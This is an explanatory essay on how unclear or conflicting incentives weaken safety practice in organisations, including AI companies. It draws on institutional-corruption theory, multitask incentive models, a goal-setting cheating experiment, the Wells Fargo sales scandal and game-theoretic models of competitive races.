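# How unclear incentives weaken safety practice in AI companies, and the evidence from banking, aviation and medicines

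## What are ambiguous incentives and institutional integrity?

An organisation has ambiguous incentives when it asks people for several things, such as speed and safety, and neither its rules nor its rewards make clear which takes priority when they conflict. Institutional integrity is the degree to which an organisation acts on its stated purposes and follows its safety rules even when doing so is to its disadvantage. Ambiguous incentives may gradually weaken institutional integrity without anyone intending it. This concern applies to any organisation whose mistakes can hurt outsiders, including banks, aircraft makers, drug companies and companies that train powerful AI models.

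Suppose an engineer works on the software inside hospital infusion pumps. Her manager tells the team "safety first", but the company pays her a bonus if the new version ships by the end of the quarter. In the last week of the quarter, she sees a test result she can't explain. It is probably harmless, and investigating it properly would take three weeks. She doesn't know whether she or her manager may delay the release, or whether that decision belongs to a committee that last met in the spring. She writes a note in the test log, and the software ships.

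The slogan "safety first" leaves open how much delay a given amount of doubt justifies, which is what she needs to know. Although it sounds like a ranking, following it literally would rule out every release, since some risk always remains, and everyone on the team knows that the company means to sell pumps.

### Failing a purpose without taking a bribe

Nobody in this story lied or stole. The political theorist Dennis Thompson began to describe failures like this in the 1990s, while studying the US Congress. His standard case is the Keating Five, five senators who pressured a regulator on behalf of Charles Keating, a savings-and-loan entrepreneur who had donated to their campaigns. At least some of them do not seem to have had a bribe-taker's motives. Legislators have to raise campaign money, and helping constituents is part of the job. Yet Thompson (2018) argues in *Theories of Institutional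 Corruption* that conduct like theirs can damage the democratic process as much as bribery does.

Thompson compares individual and institutional corruption by what the official gains, what the official gives, and what connects them. A bribed official gains personally, does a specific favour in return, and has a corrupt motive connecting the two. In institutional corruption, the gain is something the institution needs in order to work, the favour is mostly access, and the connection is the arrangement's tendency to subvert the institution's legitimate procedures, whatever anyone intended. Real cases often combine both kinds. Because the institution needs the gain, reformers cannot simply forbid it and must find another way to supply it. In one of Thompson's examples, drug research needs money, but the money need not come directly from drug companies.

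*Institutional Corruption Defined* (Lessig, 2013) defines institutional corruption as a "systemic and strategic influence", which may be legal, that diverts an institution from its purpose or weakens its ability to achieve it. Lawrence Lessig, a legal scholar, compares this influence to a magnet that pulls a compass needle away from north. "Systemic" means that the influence is regular and predictable. "Strategic" means that others use it to bring about the deviation, so ordinary laziness does not count.

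That last condition fits the pump company badly, because no one designed the bonus to get unsafe pumps. In *An 'Institution-First' Conception of Public Integrity*, the political philosopher Kirby (2021) treats corruption as only one of several ways to lose integrity, and two of the others fit the company better. In "institutional confusion", an organisation loses clarity about its purpose. In "mission-drift", it strays from its purpose, even if no private interest gains. (He reserves "duplicity" for an organisation that makes commitments it never meant to keep.) Thompson and Lessig's narrower point still applies, that decent people doing their jobs can together defeat the institution's purpose.

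Seumas Miller, whose theory the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Corruption* sets out, holds that institutional corruption requires someone who foresaw the damage, should have foreseen it, or could have avoided it. Otherwise he calls it "corrosion". His example is a court system whose funding shrinks over decades until its judgments get worse, without any magistrate being in a position to notice. Thompson objects that much institutional corruption falls between the two, because people see what is happening but reasonably regard it as part of a legitimate, if flawed, process. The term matters less than the remedy. An organisation can replace people who are at fault, but if the fault lies in the arrangement, their replacements will do the same. Thompson still holds individuals responsible for trying to change the arrangement.

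An organisation's loss of integrity is also distinct from individual dishonesty, from lawbreaking and from technical accidents. An employee who forges a test certificate may work for an organisation of high integrity, whose rules will catch her if they function. Conduct can also be both corrupt and legal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that until 1977 US companies could lawfully offer bribes to win foreign contracts. Kirby argues that integrity lies in pursuing a purpose rather than achieving it, since a medical institute may fail merely because the disease turns out to be incurable. By the same reasoning, a component failure that no reasonable test would have revealed is weak evidence about the maker's integrity. A clean record is weak evidence too, because an organisation can neglect its safety rules for years and avoid accidents by luck.

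A harder problem with applying any of this to companies is that a private firm, unlike Congress, may have no purpose it must serve. The legal scholar Newhouse (2014), in *Institutional Corruption*, imagines a bakery that may bake for profit, for charity or for fun, or switch to making candlesticks, without wronging anyone. She also imagines a drug company that sells only hair-loss and wrinkle treatments until lobbyists charm an executive into developing heart medicines. The lobbyists have corrupted the company if its purpose is to make money, but not if its purpose is to improve health. Newhouse concludes that the theory covers only fiduciaries, meaning bodies with a duty to act solely for someone else's purposes.

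The definition of institutional integrity given above avoids most of this trouble by measuring an organisation against its own stated purposes and rules. If a company has told the public it will hold back a dangerous product, it has given outsiders something to rely on. But a company that promises very little can score well, so high integrity does not guarantee safety. A company might also rewrite its rules just as they start to constrain it. Kirby allows an institution to change its purpose without losing integrity if it follows its own procedures for doing so and keeps its commitments to others. That seems a reasonable test for changes to safety rules too.

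### Unranked goals, contradictory rewards and unclear authority

People often run together several faults that the pump company happens to combine, and each can occur without the rest.

An organisation may have conflicting goals and no ranking of them. Newhouse gives the example of a university that exists for both teaching and research. The two may help each other up to a point, but they compete when a professor has one hour left to divide between them. She cites the economist Michael Jensen's argument that no one can maximise in more than one dimension at once, and adds that an organisation can still pursue several goals if it ranks or weights them. Kirby explains why the lack of a ranking does more harm in an organisation than in a person. In an organisation, many people interpret many rules, their interpretations conflict, and only a relatively clear common purpose can reliably settle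 the conflicts. That purpose need not be perfectly clear. At the pump company, for example, a rule that any unexplained test result delays the release until two engineers have explained it would help a lot, even if the bonus stayed the same.

An organisation can also have an excellent written ranking of its priorities and reward people for ignoring it. Psychologists who study "safety climate", the shared sense among staff of how much safety counts, have concentrated on this gap. Zohar (2014) argues that staff attend to the relative priority of competing demands because it indicates which behaviour is likely to be rewarded. In a talk, Zohar (2016) gives the example of workers knowing whether Joe got a reward for meeting the deadline although he broke some safety rules. For this reason Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, look to the policies managers enact, rather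 than those they formally declare, to identify a workplace's true priorities.

An experienced employee may therefore find nothing ambiguous about such a company, because she knows that deadlines come first. Newcomers are more likely to be confused, as are outsiders who have only the written policy to go by. But what employees learn about priorities can vary between teams. Zohar and Luria found meaningful differences between work groups within a single organisation, which they traced to supervisors' discretion in applying formal procedures when safety competes with productivity. They also found that the company-wide climate affected safety behaviour entirely through the climate of the immediate group. A chief executive who sincerely wants safety may therefore change very little if supervisors keep rewarding speed.

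The remaining fault concerns stop authority, the recognised power of a named person or body to halt work or a release on safety grounds. BSEE's *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), a final rule from the US offshore safety regulator, introduced both a "stop work authority" and an "ultimate work authority". According to Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II*, the first empowers personnel who see an imminent risk to stop work, and the second requires operators to define who has the final say over operational safety on a facility. The current regulations in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal rules, still list them as separate requirements. Both are needed because a right to stop work is less useful if nobody knows who may order a restart, and knowing who is in charge is little help to a worker who must find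 that person before work can stop. The pump engineer has neither the right to stop work nor a clear person with the final say. She is also exposed to diffusion of responsibility, in which each person becomes less ready to act when several people could.

### Ambiguity or plain pressure?

Clear rules and incentives do not always prevent misconduct, as some well-known scandals show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes traders cooperating, for financial gain, to manipulate LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate for lending between banks. A trader in that position knows that honesty is supposed to come before profit, but also knows that manipulation is profitable. Clear incentives can also backfire when they are meant to improve safety. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), the psychologist Cristina Banks pointed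 out that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report accidents.

Writers on organisational failure use the term "amoral calculator" for a decision-maker who weighs the costs and benefits of breaking a safety norm and breaks it when the benefits outweigh the costs. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this figure with its own explanation, normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept a breach of a safety norm because no disaster has followed it. This explanation does not depend on bad intent, but it gives a large role to production pressure, which can be an unambiguous incentive.

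If ambiguity is the cause, ranking the goals and naming who may stop the work should improve safety even if pay and deadlines stay the same. Clearer rules will change little if the cause is pressure, unless pay or deadlines change too. It is plausible that the two work together, with pressure pushing people to compromise on safety and ambiguity letting them do so without feeling that they have decided anything, but this is a guess that has to be tested against the evidence.

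### Agents, outsiders and AI companies

In economists' terms, the pump engineer is an agent and her company is the principal. A principal wants work done, and an agent does it, knows more about it and has their own interests. The engineer knows about the odd test result, and she would like the bonus. Shareholders depend on managers in the same way, and a regulator depends on a manufacturer for most of its information. That dependence is greatest under delegated certification, in which a regulator lets a company's own employees carry out part of the official approval of its product. A third-party audit, in which an outside body examines a company's practices against stated criteria, can narrow the gap in knowledge, but the auditor is also an agent with its own interests, especially if the company pays the fee.

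Making agents serve their principals better does not help people who are not principals. An external cost is harm from an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. Suppose that releasing a product early earns a company $10 million but carries a 1% chance of an accident that causes $2 billion in damage. The expected loss is $20 million, so the early release is a net loss for society as a whole. If the company would bear only a tenth of the damage, through lawsuits and lost customers, its own expected loss is $2 million, and it can expect to gain $8 million by releasing early. The remaining $18 million of expected loss falls on other people and is the external cost.

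That calculation is unambiguous, and the company can act on it without betraying any stated purpose. Thompson accepts a critic's point that a firm which pollutes and passes on lower prices is an example of market failure, not institutional corruption. Competition can make things worse by starting a race to the bottom, in which each firm cuts safety because its rivals may, though all would prefer that none did. So a company can be careless because it is confused or because it sees clearly that carelessness serves its interests, and outsiders will often find it hard to tell which.

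Frontier AI companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete hard, and an accident with their models could hurt people far outside the company. They also publish purposes and rules that others can measure them against, including safety frameworks, which set out the model capabilities a company treats as dangerous and what it will do when they appear. Barkett and colleagues argue that these companies are structurally prone to the drift that preceded earlier disasters, partly because they define, carry out and enforce such policies themselves. Barkett and colleagues also acknowledge that the AI safety community is much more aware of its risks than NASA or Boeing was at a comparable stage. It is an open question whether awareness protects a company whose reward structure stays the same.

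### What each kind of evidence can show

The evidence comes from formal models, experiments, statistical studies and accident inquiries, which support different kinds of conclusions. A formal model shows what follows from its assumptions. It can prove that careless outcomes can occur even when nobody is careless, but it cannot show that any actual firm resembles the model.

Randomised experiments give the best evidence of whether an incentive changes behaviour. The researcher assigns the incentive by chance, so a difference between the groups is unlikely to have another cause. However, an afternoon's task for small stakes is very different from a career in a company. Statistical studies of real organisations rank next, because they cover actual jobs and pay. But firms that pay for speed may differ from others in many ways, and the outcome data can mislead. Reported accidents may fall because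 there are fewer accidents or, as Banks's warning implies, because people report fewer of them.

Accident inquiries provide the strongest evidence of mechanism but weaker evidence of cause. Investigators can often obtain internal messages and question witnesses, so they may be able to establish who knew what and when. But firms that faced the same pressures without an accident are seldom investigated, so inquiries cannot show how often those pressures lead to disaster. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own cases, the *Challenger* shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which they chose because the records are so full.

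The evidence for AI companies is thinner and consists largely of published policies and the testimony of staff who left. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that resignations and revised safety policies could reflect either decline or organisations learning under difficult conditions. They propose checking whether a company's revisions follow new safety information, which would suggest learning, or competitors' moves, which would suggest slipping standards.

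## What happens when a company rewards output and only asks for care?

The pump company pays for meeting a release date but only asks for safety. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr called this kind of arrangement a folly, and an updated version of his article, *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), gives many examples. Companies hope for quality but reward shipping on schedule, "even with defects". They hope staff will report bad news early but reward good news, whether or not it is true.

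One of Kerr's cases is an insurer that judged its clerks' accuracy by counting complaints and returned cheques. Customers complained when they were underpaid but mostly kept quiet when they were overpaid. New clerks soon learned the informal rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!", though nobody at the insurer had decided that generosity mattered more than accuracy.

Kerr blames such systems partly on managers' liking for simple numbers and partly on some work being easier to see than other work. He also suspects hypocrisy, since some managers may want the behaviour they say they oppose.

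*On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) disputes the view that mixed rewards are foolish, arguing that modern organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once. That seems right but incomplete. A pump company does have to ship pumps to protect any patients, but the important questions are how strongly it rewards each goal and how much the goals compete for the same people's time. Anecdotes like Kerr's cannot answer those questions.

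### A model with two tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employee has several tasks and her employer can measure some of them better than others. A small example shows the mechanism. Call the engineer's effort on output t₁ and her effort on safety t₂. Effort costs her something, such as fatigue or lost evenings, and the cost is

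C = ½(t₁² + t₂²) + k·t₁·t₂

The squared terms make each extra hour on a task harder than the last. The number k, here between 0 and 1, measures how much the tasks compete. When k is above zero, working more on output makes safety work more tiring for her.

She gains a₁ for each unit of effort on output, mainly through the bonus, and a₂ for each unit on safety. The gain from safety may come from praise, professional pride or fear of blame, so a₂ can be above zero even if the company pays nothing for care.

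She adds effort to each task until the next unit costs her as much as it brings in. For this cost function, that gives two equations:

a₁ = t₁ + k·t₂

a₂ = t₂ + k·t₁

Multiplying the upper equation by k and subtracting it from the lower one leaves her safety effort:

t₂ = (a₂ − k·a₁) / (1 − k²)

The reward for output appears with a minus sign, so raising it lowers safety effort. With k = 0.5, the numbers are as follows.

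| Reward for output (a₁) | Reward for safety (a₂) | Output effort (t₁) | Safety effort (t₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 5/6 | 1/3 |

When the company doubles the output reward from 0.5 to 1, the engineer's safety effort falls from 1/3 to zero, even though the safety reward hasn't changed. Her manager would see a more productive engineer, because her output effort has tripled and her total effort has risen by half. To keep her safety effort at 1/3, the company would have to raise the safety reward to 0.75 as well.

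These results depend on k, which measures how much the two tasks compete. If they did not compete (k = 0), she would put 0.5 into safety whatever the output bonus. If they helped each other (k below zero), as when tidy code is both quicker to finish and less likely to fail, a bigger output bonus would increase her safety effort. In this model, paying for output therefore harms safety only when the tasks compete. The danger is greatest when the same hours could go to either task, as they could in the last week of the pump company's quarter.

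### Why a weak bonus can be the best one

A company can pay more for safety only if it can measure it. Safety is hard to measure because accidents are rare, and three weeks spent investigating a test result that turns out to be harmless look much like three weeks wasted. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that if an employer cannot measure one of two competing tasks, it can encourage that task through pay only by rewarding the other task less.

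Each extra unit of output effort in the example displaces k units of safety effort. If the company measures output without error, the best output bonus is therefore the value of a unit of output effort minus k times the value of a unit of safety effort. If both kinds of effort are worth 1 per unit and k is 0.5, the best bonus is 0.5. Paying the full value of output would be right if output were the engineer's only task, but here it would leave her and the company jointly worse off.

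The "best" bonus here is the one that is best for the company, without counting harm to outsiders. If the company would bear only a tenth of the harm from an accident, a unit of safety effort is worth 0.1 to it instead of 1. Its best bonus then rises to 0.95, and the engineer's safety effort drops from 1/3 to 1/30.

Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of home repairs. A client can easily check whether a builder finishes on time but cannot measure courtesy or attention to detail. They assume that the builder cares only about his total effort, that he will do a certain amount without extra pay, and that the job is worthless if he neglects what the client cannot measure. Any bonus for punctuality then leads him to put all his effort into finishing on time, so the client does best to offer a fixed price. With a fixed price, the builder doesn't mind how he divides his effort, so he may as well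 divide it as the client asks. Asking for care without rewarding it can therefore work, provided that no bonus draws effort away from it.

Besides adjusting pay, employers can also divide the work, giving easily measured tasks to one person with a strong bonus and hard-to-measure tasks to another without one. Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge that this may be impossible where a worker can always trade attention to detail for speed. Employers can also restrict what people may do. Holmstrom and Milgrom see the rigid rules of bureaucracies as a sensible response to work that is hard to measure and reward. A rule that delays a release when a test result is unexplained is one example, since nobody has to measure the engineer's diligence.

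The real-world evidence Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fits the model but is indirect, and none of it concerns accidents. Electronics firms tended to use their own sales staff, rather than outside agents, where individual sales were hard to measure. Fast-food franchisees keep at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of nearly identical company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that this is because a strong bonus would lead the managers to neglect the restaurant's long-term value.

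### Missing a target by one word

Unlike the engineer in the model, who only shifts her effort, real employees can also misreport what they have done. *Goal Setting as a Motivator of Unethical Behavior* (Schweitzer, Ordóñez and Douma, 2004) tested whether targets encourage misreporting. The researchers asked 154 undergraduates to make words from seven letters in each of seven one-minute rounds. They told some students only to do their best and gave others a target of nine words a round, the 90th percentile of performance in a pilot study. The rest had the same target plus $2 for each round in which they reached it.

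The students then checked their own answers, with a dictionary and plenty of time, and reported whether they had made nine valid words in each round. The experimenters left the room, and the students put their workbooks and their reports in separate boxes. Each student had a unique set of letters in an extra round, which let the researchers match workbooks to reports without learning anyone's name.

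Among students told to do their best, 10.5% overstated their results at least once. The share was 22.7% among those given a target with no payment for reaching it, and 30.2% among those paid for reaching it. Students overstated most often when they had just missed the target. In rounds where they had made eight valid words, they claimed nine or more 15% of the time with no target, 34% with an unpaid target and 48% with a paid one. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because careless students would have understated their results about as often as they overstated them, and students with targets did not.

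The difference between the paid and unpaid targets was not statistically significant, so the experiment does not show that the money had any further effect. The evidence that the unpaid target had an effect is also fairly weak, since the result only just reached significance on a one-sided test. Most students in every group were honest. Students seem to have found it easier to report eight words as nine than to steal. Of those who could pay themselves, only one took money without claiming to have earned it, and that was a single dollar.

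Schweitzer and colleagues warn that the effect may disappear where others can see the results and hold people accountable. A safety test that only one engineer understands is closer to the experiment's private conditions than a count of finished pumps is. Still, the participants were students playing a word game, and later laboratory experiments on goals and cheating have given less consistent results.

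The study became part of a wider debate about targets. *Goals Gone Wild* (Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2009) argued that managers set goals too freely and overlook their side effects. One of its examples was the Ford Pinto, a small car of the 1970s. According to CBS News's summary, management required the car to weigh under 2,000 pounds and cost under $2,000, and the designers met these targets partly by putting the fuel tank in a vulnerable place. Some Pintos exploded when hit from behind.

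Edwin Locke and Gary Latham, who had spent decades documenting the benefits of goals, replied that this case was built on anecdotes. Their 1990 review had covered nearly 400 studies, most of which looked at how specific, difficult goals improve performance. They accepted the word-game result but asked whether it was typical. In *On Good Scholarship, Goal Setting, and Scholars Gone Wild* (2009), Ordóñez, Schweitzer and colleagues answered that it was atypical because goal-setting experiments have seldom given people the chance to cheat, which was the point they were making. They agreed that anecdotes do not prove causes, and said that laboratory experiments are a poor way to measure how large an effect is in a real organisation.

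Both sides agree that goals usually raise performance and sometimes do harm, but they disagree about how often the harm occurs and how serious it is. Locke and Latham's caution about its frequency is fair, since nobody has good figures. But hundreds of studies that did not measure the harm offer little reassurance to a company whose rare failures could be very large.

### Wells Fargo's sales targets

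Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, operated in roughly this way for more than a decade. Its branch-banking division, the Community Bank, set sales targets for products such as current accounts and credit cards. In September 2016, the bank agreed to pay $185 million to settle cases brought by two federal regulators and the Los Angeles City Attorney. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017), staff had opened 1.5 million bank accounts and issued 565,000 credit cards without customers' consent. The Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report* (2017) gives a matching total of "as many as 2.1 million". The bank later raised its own estimate to about 3.5 million, and in 2020 it agreed to pay $3 billion to settle federal criminal and civil investigations.

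Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) gives the fullest account of the causes. The bank's independent directors commissioned it from a law firm, which interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents, though Carrie Tolstedt, the head of the Community Bank, declined to be interviewed. The directors were also investigating events that happened while they were overseeing the bank. A background paper from the California State Assembly notes that the "independent" directors were the whole board except the bank's president, and that the four who oversaw the inquiry included the chair of the board's risk committee. Bloxham (2017), in *Here's How Wells Fargo's Board Of Directors Just Failed Customers*, complains that the report largely ignores the board's central role. The report is therefore probably more reliable on what happened in the branches than on how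 much blame the directors deserve.

Managers in the Community Bank called the sales targets "50/50 plans" because they expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily and monthly reports ranked managers, and promotion and bonuses depended on results. The "Jump into January" campaign raised daily targets for January, and some staff held back accounts from December to count them in the new year. Many employees believed they could lose their jobs for missing a target, and sometimes they did.

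Wells Fargo also had a written statement of its values, and its rules prohibited opening accounts without permission. Between January 2011 and March 2016 it dismissed about 5,300 people for sales violations. An employee could lose her job for missing the target or for cheating to reach it, but the cheating might go unnoticed. The bank's directors found that staff who broke the rules blamed sales pressure more often than bonuses, although bonuses made the problem worse by giving too much weight to sales. In the model, the reward for output includes keeping one's job, so a company that cuts bonuses but keeps the rankings and threats may change little.

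The bank's own data support this account. A consulting firm measured the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum, since an empty account is often one that nobody wanted. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012 as the targets became harder to reach. It began to recover in 2013, when growth in the targets slowed, and passed 95% by 2016. Allegations of misconduct rose and then fell, peaking at the end of 2013. The timing suggests that the targets mattered, but the bank also began to police sales more closely in the same period, so the targets cannot explain all of the change.

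Senior people could have stopped this much earlier. Regional leaders told the Community Bank's management that the targets were producing accounts that customers neither needed nor used. Management tolerated these accounts as a by-product of selling and blamed the remaining problems on individual wrongdoers. The bank's motto for its divisions, "run it like you own it", applied to risk control as well as to business. Risk managers answered mainly to the heads of the divisions whose risks they were assessing, and the chief risk officer of the whole bank could do little more than try to persuade Tolstedt. John Stumpf, the chief executive, kept concluding that a few bad employees were at fault.

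The board first heard sales practices described as a "noteworthy risk" in February 2014, after newspaper articles about Los Angeles. In May 2015, managers told its risk committee about 230 dismissals but not the division's much higher total, which the committee had asked for. The directors say they learned of the 5,300 dismissals from the settlements in September 2016. They concede that they should have demanded more detailed plans, centralised risk control sooner and pushed harder for Tolstedt's removal.

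The bank then ended its product sales targets and, in January 2017, began basing branch bonuses on customer service. The board dismissed five senior executives of the Community Bank for cause and cancelled or took back more than $180 million in executive pay, including about $69 million from Stumpf and $66 million from Tolstedt.

The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, imposed a different kind of penalty in 2018. According to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026), it barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. To have this asset cap lifted, the bank had to improve its governance and risk management and complete an outside review of the improvements. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap on June 3, 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), and ended the rest of the enforcement action the following March, after a further outside review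 (Federal Reserve, 2026). Unlike a one-off fine, the cap made growth, which the bank's managers had prized above all, depend on the controls they had neglected. The bank still took seven years to get the cap lifted, which suggests that a large organisation repairs this kind of damage slowly.

### Bankers who had every reason to be careful

A 2011 study by the economists Rüdiger Fahlenbrach and René Stulz found that banks whose chief executives had incentives closer to those of shareholders did no better in the financial crisis of 2008, and found some evidence that they did worse. Those banks should have done better if badly designed pay were the main reason that banks take dangerous risks. Larger cash bonuses and stock options were not associated with worse results either. The chief executives had not sold their shares in advance, and many lost enormous sums.

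This finding counts against the simple explanation that executives knowingly gambled because their pay protected them. They may have misjudged the risks, perhaps trusting the credit ratings on mortgage securities as others did. The finding is also compatible with the problem of external costs. Shareholders do not bear all the losses when a bank fails, so a chief executive who serves them faithfully may still take risks that creditors and taxpayers would refuse. The finding suggests that we should not expect too much from shares or deferred pay as a remedy. It is weaker evidence about branch staff, whose targets were quite unlike a chief executive's share package.

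Workplace culture may also matter more than pay. Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal tested this in 2014 with 128 employees of a large international bank. Each employee tossed a coin ten times in private and reported the results, knowing that each winning toss could earn about $20. Beforehand, some answered questions about their work at the bank and others answered questions about everyday life. The group asked about everyday life reported winning 51.6% of the time, close to the honest rate of 50%. The group asked about work reported 58.2%. The researchers could not tell who had lied, but luck is unlikely to explain the gap. Reminding people in other industries of their jobs had no such effect.

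In 2019, Zoe Rahwan, Erez Yoeli and Barbara Fasolo reported a similar experiment with bankers in the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region. Reminding them of their jobs did not make them significantly more dishonest. Differences between banks or countries could explain why the results differed. Banks that let researchers test their employees' honesty may also be unusual, so neither result can safely be generalized to the whole industry. Neither experiment changed how the bankers were paid, so they don't show whether the bank in the 2014 study had taught its staff to cheat through its rewards or in some other way.

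## When does competition make firms less careful?

Managers often have rivals in mind when they set the bonuses and sales targets that draw employees away from care. If a company that makes hospital pumps delays a release by three weeks, hospitals may sign contracts with a competitor that didn't wait. But competition can also reward care, since few hospitals want pumps with a bad safety record. Which effect is stronger depends largely on how much a firm gains from moving quickly, who pays for an accident, and what each firm expects its rivals to do.

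### Two firms and one prize

Suppose two firms are racing to launch similar products, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. Each firm can be careful or fast. If both make the same choice, they have even chances of winning, but a fast firm beats a careful one 90% of the time. Each fast firm also adds an independent 10% chance of a disaster in which each firm loses L, so with two fast firms the chance of disaster is 19% (1 − 0.9 × 0.9).

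| This firm | Its rival | This firm's expected result | L = 100 | L = 420 | L = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Fast | Careful | 90 − 0.1L | 80 | 48 | 40 |
| Careful | Fast | 10 − 0.1L | 0 | −32 | −40 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 − 0.19L | 31 | −29.8 | −45 |

When L is 100, a firm does better by going fast whatever its rival does. It gets 80 instead of 50 against a careful rival, and 31 instead of 0 against a fast one. So both go fast and expect 31 each, although each would get 50 if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and it can arise even when everyone is clear about their priorities.

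A large enough L makes care the better choice. Against a careful rival, going fast raises a firm's expected winnings by 40 (from 50 to 90) and the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points, so care is better when 0.1L exceeds 40, or L exceeds 400. Against a fast rival, going fast also adds 40 to expected winnings but raises the chance of disaster by only 9 points, from 10% to 19%, so L must exceed about 444. The threshold is higher because the disaster may happen anyway when the rival is fast, which makes a firm's own care slightly less useful.

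When L is below 400, a promise to be careful does little unless someone punishes firms that break it, because a firm that believes its rival's promise still gains by going fast. With L at 100, a firm gains 30 or 31 by going fast, depending on what its rival does, so a certain fine of 32 would make care the better choice in either case. If inspectors caught only half of the fast firms, the fine would have to be above 62. Both firms should welcome such a rule, because each would then expect 50 instead of 31 and neither would pay the fine.

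When L is between 400 and 444, it is stable for both firms to be careful or for both to be fast, because each prefers to match the other. Keeping both firms careful doesn't require enforcement, but each needs assurance that its rival will be careful. At L = 420, care is the better choice for a firm that thinks its rival is at least 53% likely to be careful. A firm might provide enough assurance by letting its rival's engineers watch its safety tests.

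That range is narrow because a rival's haste barely changes how much a firm gains by being careful. If each fast firm created a 50% chance of disaster instead of 10%, the range would run from 80 to 160. Above the upper limit, a firm does better by being careful, whatever its rival does.

L is the firm's own loss from a disaster, which may be far less than the total damage. Suppose a disaster causes damage of 5,000 but each firm owns only 300. Even if a court orders full compensation, a bankrupt firm loses only what it has, so L stays at 300 and both firms go fast. Each expects to lose 7, but would expect to lose 20 if it alone slowed down. These figures would be the same if the damage were 50,000. For this reason, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies may give too little weight to catastrophes that exceed their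 ability to pay.

### A race in which knowledge is dangerous

The two firms in the example are equally capable, and both know it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams of different ability and shows how the danger changes with what the teams know. The race in the paper is to build the first powerful AI system, but the model fits any race in which the winner gains a great deal.

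Each of n teams receives a random capability between 0 and µ, then chooses a safety level s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, and its project succeeds with probability s or otherwise ends in disaster. Each team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster. The "enmity" e ranges from 0, where a team does not mind who wins, to 1, where a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than cutting precautions does.

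Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team wants to change given what the others are doing. If no team knows any capability, including its own, the calculation is short. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway in 1/n of cases, and in those it has added ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when

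s = µ / (e·n)

or at total safety if that number is above 1. Safety therefore falls as teams become more numerous or more hostile, and rises as skill becomes more important.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. Putting numbers into them gives these chances of disaster:

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Weight of skill (µ) | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
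|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Knowledge of capabilities increases the danger because it lets teams see when a gamble would help them. When all capabilities are known, the leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by e. A large lead leaves it room for precautions, but a close rival drives it to take large risks. If teams know only their own capability, only the weak ones gamble, and a weak team can win only when all the others are weak too.

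There are exceptions. When skill counts for little and enmity is low, teams can be safer knowing every team's capability than knowing only their own (last row). Extra teams can also reduce the risk if each knows only its own capability and skill counts for a lot. With e = 0.5 and µ = 5, the risk falls from 3% with two teams to 1.3% with five, because the winner of a larger field is less likely to be weak.

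These percentages depend on very strong assumptions: there is one race with one finish, every team is equally hostile to every other, and no customer or regulator intervenes. They also reflect only knowledge about capability, whereas in the two-firm example with L at 420, learning that a rival is careful makes care worthwhile. It may therefore help if companies disclose how they test their products but hurt if they disclose how close they are to the next one, though it is hard to reveal their testing without hinting at their progress. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust.

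### What helps rivals cooperate

All three authors of *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* were affiliated with OpenAI. The company published a summary, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), which accepts that competitive pressure could lead AI companies to under-invest in safety. Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make a firm readier to be careful in the expectation that others will be too, and each corresponds to a number in the two-firm example:

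- **High trust:** the firm thinks its rival is likely to be careful.
- **Shared upside:** it gains a lot if both are careful (the 50).
- **Low exposure:** it loses little if it alone is careful (the 0, when L is 100).
- **Low advantage:** it gains little by going fast against a careful rival (the 80).
- **Shared downside:** it does badly if both go fast (the 31).

Trust alone is not enough to make firms careful. With L at 100, a firm that is certain its rival will be careful still does better by cutting corners, which gives it 80 rather than 50. Trust can change the firm's choice only after something else, such as a fine or a larger L, has changed the payoffs. A close race gives firms more reason to cut corners, because a small gain in speed is then more likely to decide who wins.

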